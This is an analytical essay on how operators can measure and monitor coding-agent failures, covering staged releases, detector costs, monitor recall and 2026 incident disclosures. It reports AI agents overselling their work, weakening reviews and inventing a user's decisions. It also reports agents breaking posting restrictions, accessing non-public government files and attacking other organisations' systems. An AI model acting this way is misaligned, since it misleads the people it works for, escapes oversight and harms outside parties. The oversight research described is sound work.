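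Companies have chosen to explain only a few such waves of complaints, so we can't calculate how often a fault is behind them. Even when there is a real fault, some of the evidence that users share will be wrong. In April 2026, people cited falling benchmark scores as proof that Claude had declined. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed only slightly on the tasks the sets shared.

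### Releasing changes so that declines show

Judging by the last row of the sample-size table, the easiest improvement is probably to record the version of the agent, the model, the settings, the server and any experiments running in every session's log. The operator can then compare failure rates between these subgroups. If a fault misrouted 0.8% of sessions, the operator would find 20 misrouted sessions among about 2,500, and could detect the fault by comparing them with correctly routed ones. Without the server's identity, it would need 140,000 sessions from before the fault and as many from after it. OpenAI made a similar change to its feedback command during the Codex investigation, so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had served the conversation.

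An operator that compares many subgroups will also get more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 comparisons produce about five false alarms when nothing is wrong, and a single test repeated every day produces about 18 a year. Dividing the threshold by 100 corrects for the 100 comparisons. The operator would then need about 40 misrouted sessions instead of 20 to detect a problem, but it would still find that many among 5,000 sessions.

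Another weakness of comparing one month with the next is that users, their projects and the news change in the meantime. The operator can avoid this with a gradual release, giving the new version to a random 5% of users and comparing them with the other 95% over the same days. A news story that prompts more people to complain then affects both groups.

Suppose an update to the imaginary agent doubles unrequested overwrites from 0.5% to 1% of sessions. With its imperfect detector, the operator needs about 9,200 sessions on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and 5% of users produce that many in five and a half days. Over that time, the update would cause about 46 extra overwrites. If the operator had released it to everyone at once, there would have been about 920. (If failures cluster by user, the trial has to run for longer.)

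Releasing to a small group first, as Anthropic already did in 2025, is not enough by itself. If the imaginary operator watched 10,000 sessions on a new version and a fault affected 0.8% of them, it would see about 32 extra failures on top of the usual 1,000. Chance alone often produces a larger difference. The group has to be big enough to reveal the smallest decline the operator cares about, and the trial has to last long enough for slow faults to appear. A test that ended within an hour could not have caught the bug in resumed sessions. After the 2026 decline, Anthropic promised gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. It also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

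The operator should also establish a baseline for complaints by counting them per 10,000 sessions, separately for each version and type of failure, in ordinary months as well as bad ones. Vague complaints that the agent has got worse arrive all the time, so a small increase in them is hard to notice. An increase is much easier to notice when the symptom is specific and its baseline is near zero. Even a handful of reports of Thai words in English answers would have been worth investigating at once. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases a change.

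## Using logs to watch for rare and severe actions

Comparing the failure rates of two versions works only for failures that happen fairly often. Suppose 10 of the imaginary agent's 5,000 overwrites each month destroy something the user can't replace, such as a shop's only list of unpaid orders. That is one session in 100,000. If the operator reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random, it has a 3% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

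A precise rate is also less useful here than it is for common failures. The operator mainly wants to find each case so it can stop the session, warn the user while a backup still exists, and fix the cause before it happens to someone else. A sample would miss nearly all the cases, so the operator has to run a detector on every session and have people check what it flags.

### Sorting a million sessions

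Suppose the detector marks 95% of the severe failures and 1% of all other sessions. That gives about 10,000 false alarms for nine or ten real cases. A second, slower model rereads each marked session and upholds 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms:

| | Severe failures | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in the month | 10 | 999,990 |
| Marked by the detector | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
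| Upheld by the second model | about 9 | about 200 |

People then have to read about 209 sessions a month, or seven a day, and only 4% of those contain a severe failure. At $10 per session, this costs about $2,100 a month. If such a data loss costs the user $50,000, the reading is worth its cost even if a warning saves the data only once a year.

The second model discards about one severe failure every two months. To find those failures, people would have to read another 9,800 sessions a month, at a cost of about $200,000 for each extra failure found. The second model is therefore worth using if a severe failure causes $50,000 in losses, but not if it causes $1 million.

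The detector also has to cover enough of each session, because steps that can each look acceptable may together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that worked on its own for very long periods. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. This kind of monitoring can take a lot of compute. In a session of 100 tool calls, a monitor that reprocessed everything after each call would process 5,050 calls in total, compared with 100 if it processed each call once, so an operator has to choose how often to check.

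### What makes an action severe

One simple approach is to check only irreversible actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figure only partly describes coding agents.

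If that 0.8% rate applied to the imaginary agent, 800,000 of the month's 100 million tool calls would be irreversible, or 160 for every unrequested overwrite. The user would have wanted most of them. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Whether an overwrite is irreversible also depends on whether the user has a backup, which the log may not show.

The study also provides little information about the rarest and worst actions. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's software grouped similar calls and dropped any group with too few calls or customers. The researchers couldn't open the underlying data to check Claude's classifications, or reliably link separate calls into sessions. They suspected that many of the riskiest-looking groups were security tests, but had no way to confirm it.

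*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research lab Transluce, uses a broader definition of severity. A case is severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product, or if the misconduct was blatant and persistent or apparently malicious. In one session, the agent asked the user 16 questions through a broken tool that returned empty answers. The agent then made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. This did little lasting damage because the user objected and the agent's change was reversed, but Transluce still counts it as severe because the agent had invented a record of the user's decisions.

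OpenAI appears to have put more weight on what actually happened. It gave a low severity rating to a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out before it ran. The same command could do damage next time, so an operator should record what an action could have done as well as what it did.

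### Severe cases in public coding sessions

Transluce looked for two kinds of misconduct. Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review of the agent's work without the user's permission. The researchers examined about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from their own staff's use of coding agents:

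| | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce staff, all cases | Transluce staff, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Transluce's introduction gives a severe rate of around 2% for each behaviour across all 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone. With both sources combined, each rate is about 1.1%.

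Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using written instructions. Claude Fable drafted these instructions from a short description and some annotated examples, and the researchers then revised them. The researchers ran early versions of the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked as severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. For each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and decided whether the original verdict should stand.

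These checks were mainly meant to remove false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol could overturn a severe verdict, but it never reviewed sessions Opus had cleared, so it couldn't catch severe cases Opus had missed. Opus also had to treat a case as not severe if the transcript left any real doubt. Both choices probably lower the severe rates, but Transluce gives no precision or recall figures to show by how much.

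The staff sessions are some evidence that false alarms were rare. Opus marked at most one of 3,671 as severe evasion, so its false-alarm rate on those sessions must have been far below 1%. But Transluce notes that many sessions had no review process, and a judge would find little in such sessions to mistake for evasion.

One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half of the SWE-chat total. Transluce suggests that this person's projects may have had more explicit review rules for an agent to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%, well below the 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3% that would apply if the sessions were independent.

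The results also mostly describe one model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Opus 5 judged for overselling. Transluce warns against comparing its rates for different models, because people gave the models different work.

Comparing the overselling rate of 34.7% with a count of developers' objections may also show how much of this behaviour goes unchallenged. Tang and colleagues counted only misreporting that developers objected to, and found about 18 episodes per 100 sessions in a larger collection that overlaps with SWE-chat. The definitions differ, but some of the gap probably consists of false or unsupported claims that nobody challenged.

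### When a monitor catches every report

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents that its own employees use. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, so the number of real cases was lower. The lack of alerts at the highest level is good news if the monitor can reliably detect such cases, but the company can't measure that from its ordinary logs because they contain no known examples.

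OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported. How much this proves depends on how many reports there were. If the monitor's recall is r and the reports are independent, it has a chance of rⁿ of catching all n of them. The lowest recall that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which that chance is 5%:

lower bound on recall = 0.05^(1/n)

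| Reports, all caught | Recall is probably at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

Without the number of reports, a reader can't tell which row applies to OpenAI. A perfect record on five reports would be compatible with a monitor that misses almost half of what employees notice. (For larger numbers, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n, the same rule that applies when readers find no failures in n random sessions.)

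The reports may also be less independent than they look. If one fault led to 20 similar reports, the monitor needed to detect only one kind of failure to catch them all.

The bound also covers only failures that people notice. Users of the imaginary agent notice 2,000 of its 5,000 overwrites. A monitor that caught all 2,000 of these but only half of the other 3,000 would have a recall of 70%, yet it would have flagged every overwrite that users reported, no matter how many reports they sent. OpenAI's claim is still useful, because a monitor that had missed several failures reported by employees would clearly have a problem.

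Researchers outside the companies have had few ways to check monitors. METR (2025) noted that there was no public collection of realistic agent sessions with known misconduct, and released MALT, a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts. Some of the misconduct arose naturally, and in other cases METR had prompted the model to misbehave. A monitor's recall on the prompted cases may overstate its recall on natural misconduct, for the same reason as its recall on planted failures.

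OpenAI tested the monitor for its long-running model by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no numbers. It had also used the observed failures to develop its new evaluations and safeguards, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. The company could test the safeguards only when the model misbehaved again during the replay, which it didn't always do.

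### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The long-running model's problems appeared in tests and during limited use inside OpenAI. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post them on GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions and posted them there. OpenAI says it found the problems early because of close monitoring. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards, and restored limited access after testing them.

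The company quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody seems to have suffered from this, but it shows how little time there can be to undo a public action.

The first warning of the Medicare breach came from old logs. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion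 either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the first to raise the alarm about an attack on its systems, which it disclosed on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened. Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

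None of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents above involved a coding tool that customers were using. The Medicare access, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during evaluations, although the organisations affected were real. OpenAI's employees used the long-running model for their own work, which is closer to deployment, but they were a small group that the company watched closely. An operator can't count these incidents among the failures of a product on sale, because they come from different sessions, often with different safeguards. According to Information Age, the agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual protections of OpenAI's public models. The incidents are still useful as tests of how well companies search their own logs.

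Incident reports published by companies can't show how common severe actions are. In September, OpenAI published six reports of misconduct along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on what it will disclose. OpenAI warned that the reports were not evidence of how often misconduct occurs, as NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes. Disclosure also depends on what a company considers worth reporting. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, but said nothing because it did not regard this as a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders had made them public.

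### Measuring the delay

With severe failures, finding a case late can be almost as bad as missing it. If the imaginary operator's users keep backups for 30 days, a warning after 54 days does nothing to save their files. The operator should therefore measure how long each step takes. The Medicare case shows why one total isn't enough:

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
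|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI records the incident internally | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | about 36 hours |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the delay from 18 June, the date in the United States. About two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the incident. A better detector could have shortened that part, but not the next four weeks, when OpenAI knew about the incident and hadn't yet told Australia. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

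Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. According to Tom's Hardware, these include cases that affect somebody outside the company, though OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as it can. Security can be a good reason to delay publication until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

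An average delay can also mislead because it leaves out failures that nobody has found yet. Suppose the imaginary operator finds half of its severe failures within a day and the other half after 100 days. At the end of the first month, it will have found only the first half and will report an average delay of under a day. A better measure is the share of each month's severe failures found within a day, a week and 90 days. To calculate these shares, the operator needs an estimate of recall, because the total includes failures it never finds.

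Even a fast monitor may be too late to prevent damage. The script that deleted the 48,218 files finished in 103 seconds. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, explains that the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions separately from the agent's work. An action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and stopping the session doesn't undo it. OpenAI tells these customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. Requiring approval slows the user down, so it makes sense mainly for the small share of actions that could do lasting harm.

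### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with logging and incident reporting, but they don't cover most coding failures. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Their providers must keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The high-risk categories include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not ordinary coding agents. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

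Under the Act, the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty can cover incidents involving a coding agent built on one of these models. But a serious incident means something like a death, serious harm to health or property, or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, so the invoice developer's loss of sample orders would be far too minor to count.

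California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also applies to the developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns physical harm or catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027. Neither state requires companies to keep logs of ordinary coding sessions.

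The Medicare access probably did not meet California's definition, given what OpenAI says it found. Even when an incident meets the definition, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers it, so if a company takes 54 days to find an incident in its logs, those days don't count. A company that rarely searches its logs will also have less to report than one that searches carefully, so these deadlines do little to encourage monitoring.

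### Monitoring and privacy

To watch for severe actions, the operator has to let software read everything in every session, including customers' code, their clients' personal details and any passwords that appear on the screen. This is easier to justify when employees are using their own company's agents, as at OpenAI, because employers already monitor many of the systems their staff use. Customers have more reason to object, since a small company, for example, may be working on a product that competes with the operator's.

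Automatic monitoring can limit how many sessions people read. In the example above, people read 209 of a million sessions, far fewer than the 3,000 the operator might read to estimate its failure rate. But strangers still read the work of about 200 users who did nothing unusual and had no severe failure. Reducing false alarms therefore protects privacy as well as saving money.

Coverage for customers is also incomplete. OpenAI's system doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of the two main ways developers connect to its models. For some other requests, it can send an alert but can't stop the agent. If a customer has an agreement under which OpenAI doesn't retain its data, an alert may arrive without a reason, and the customer has to use its own records to work out what the agent did.

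Deleting logs early protects users but prevents later searches for past failures. OpenAI found the Medicare access because records from June still existed in August. Had it kept them for only 30 days, it might never have known. The imaginary operator could keep full transcripts for 30 days and a shorter record for a year. The shorter record would include the commands that changed or deleted files, but not the users' messages or the files' contents. Searching it would miss some failures because it wouldn't show what the user had asked for. The operator could still find every session that ran a particular destructive command and contact the people affected.

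The operator also has to decide which user sessions its staff may read. A fair rule would let them read a session without asking the user only if the monitor flags possible severe and lasting damage, and would require them to tell the user that they read it. For less serious failures, they should ask first. This rule would keep staff from reading sessions the monitor didn't flag, so the operator couldn't use those sessions to find out what the monitor misses. It would have to estimate the monitor's recall from planted failures and from the logs of users who have agreed to share them, which would make the estimate less certain.
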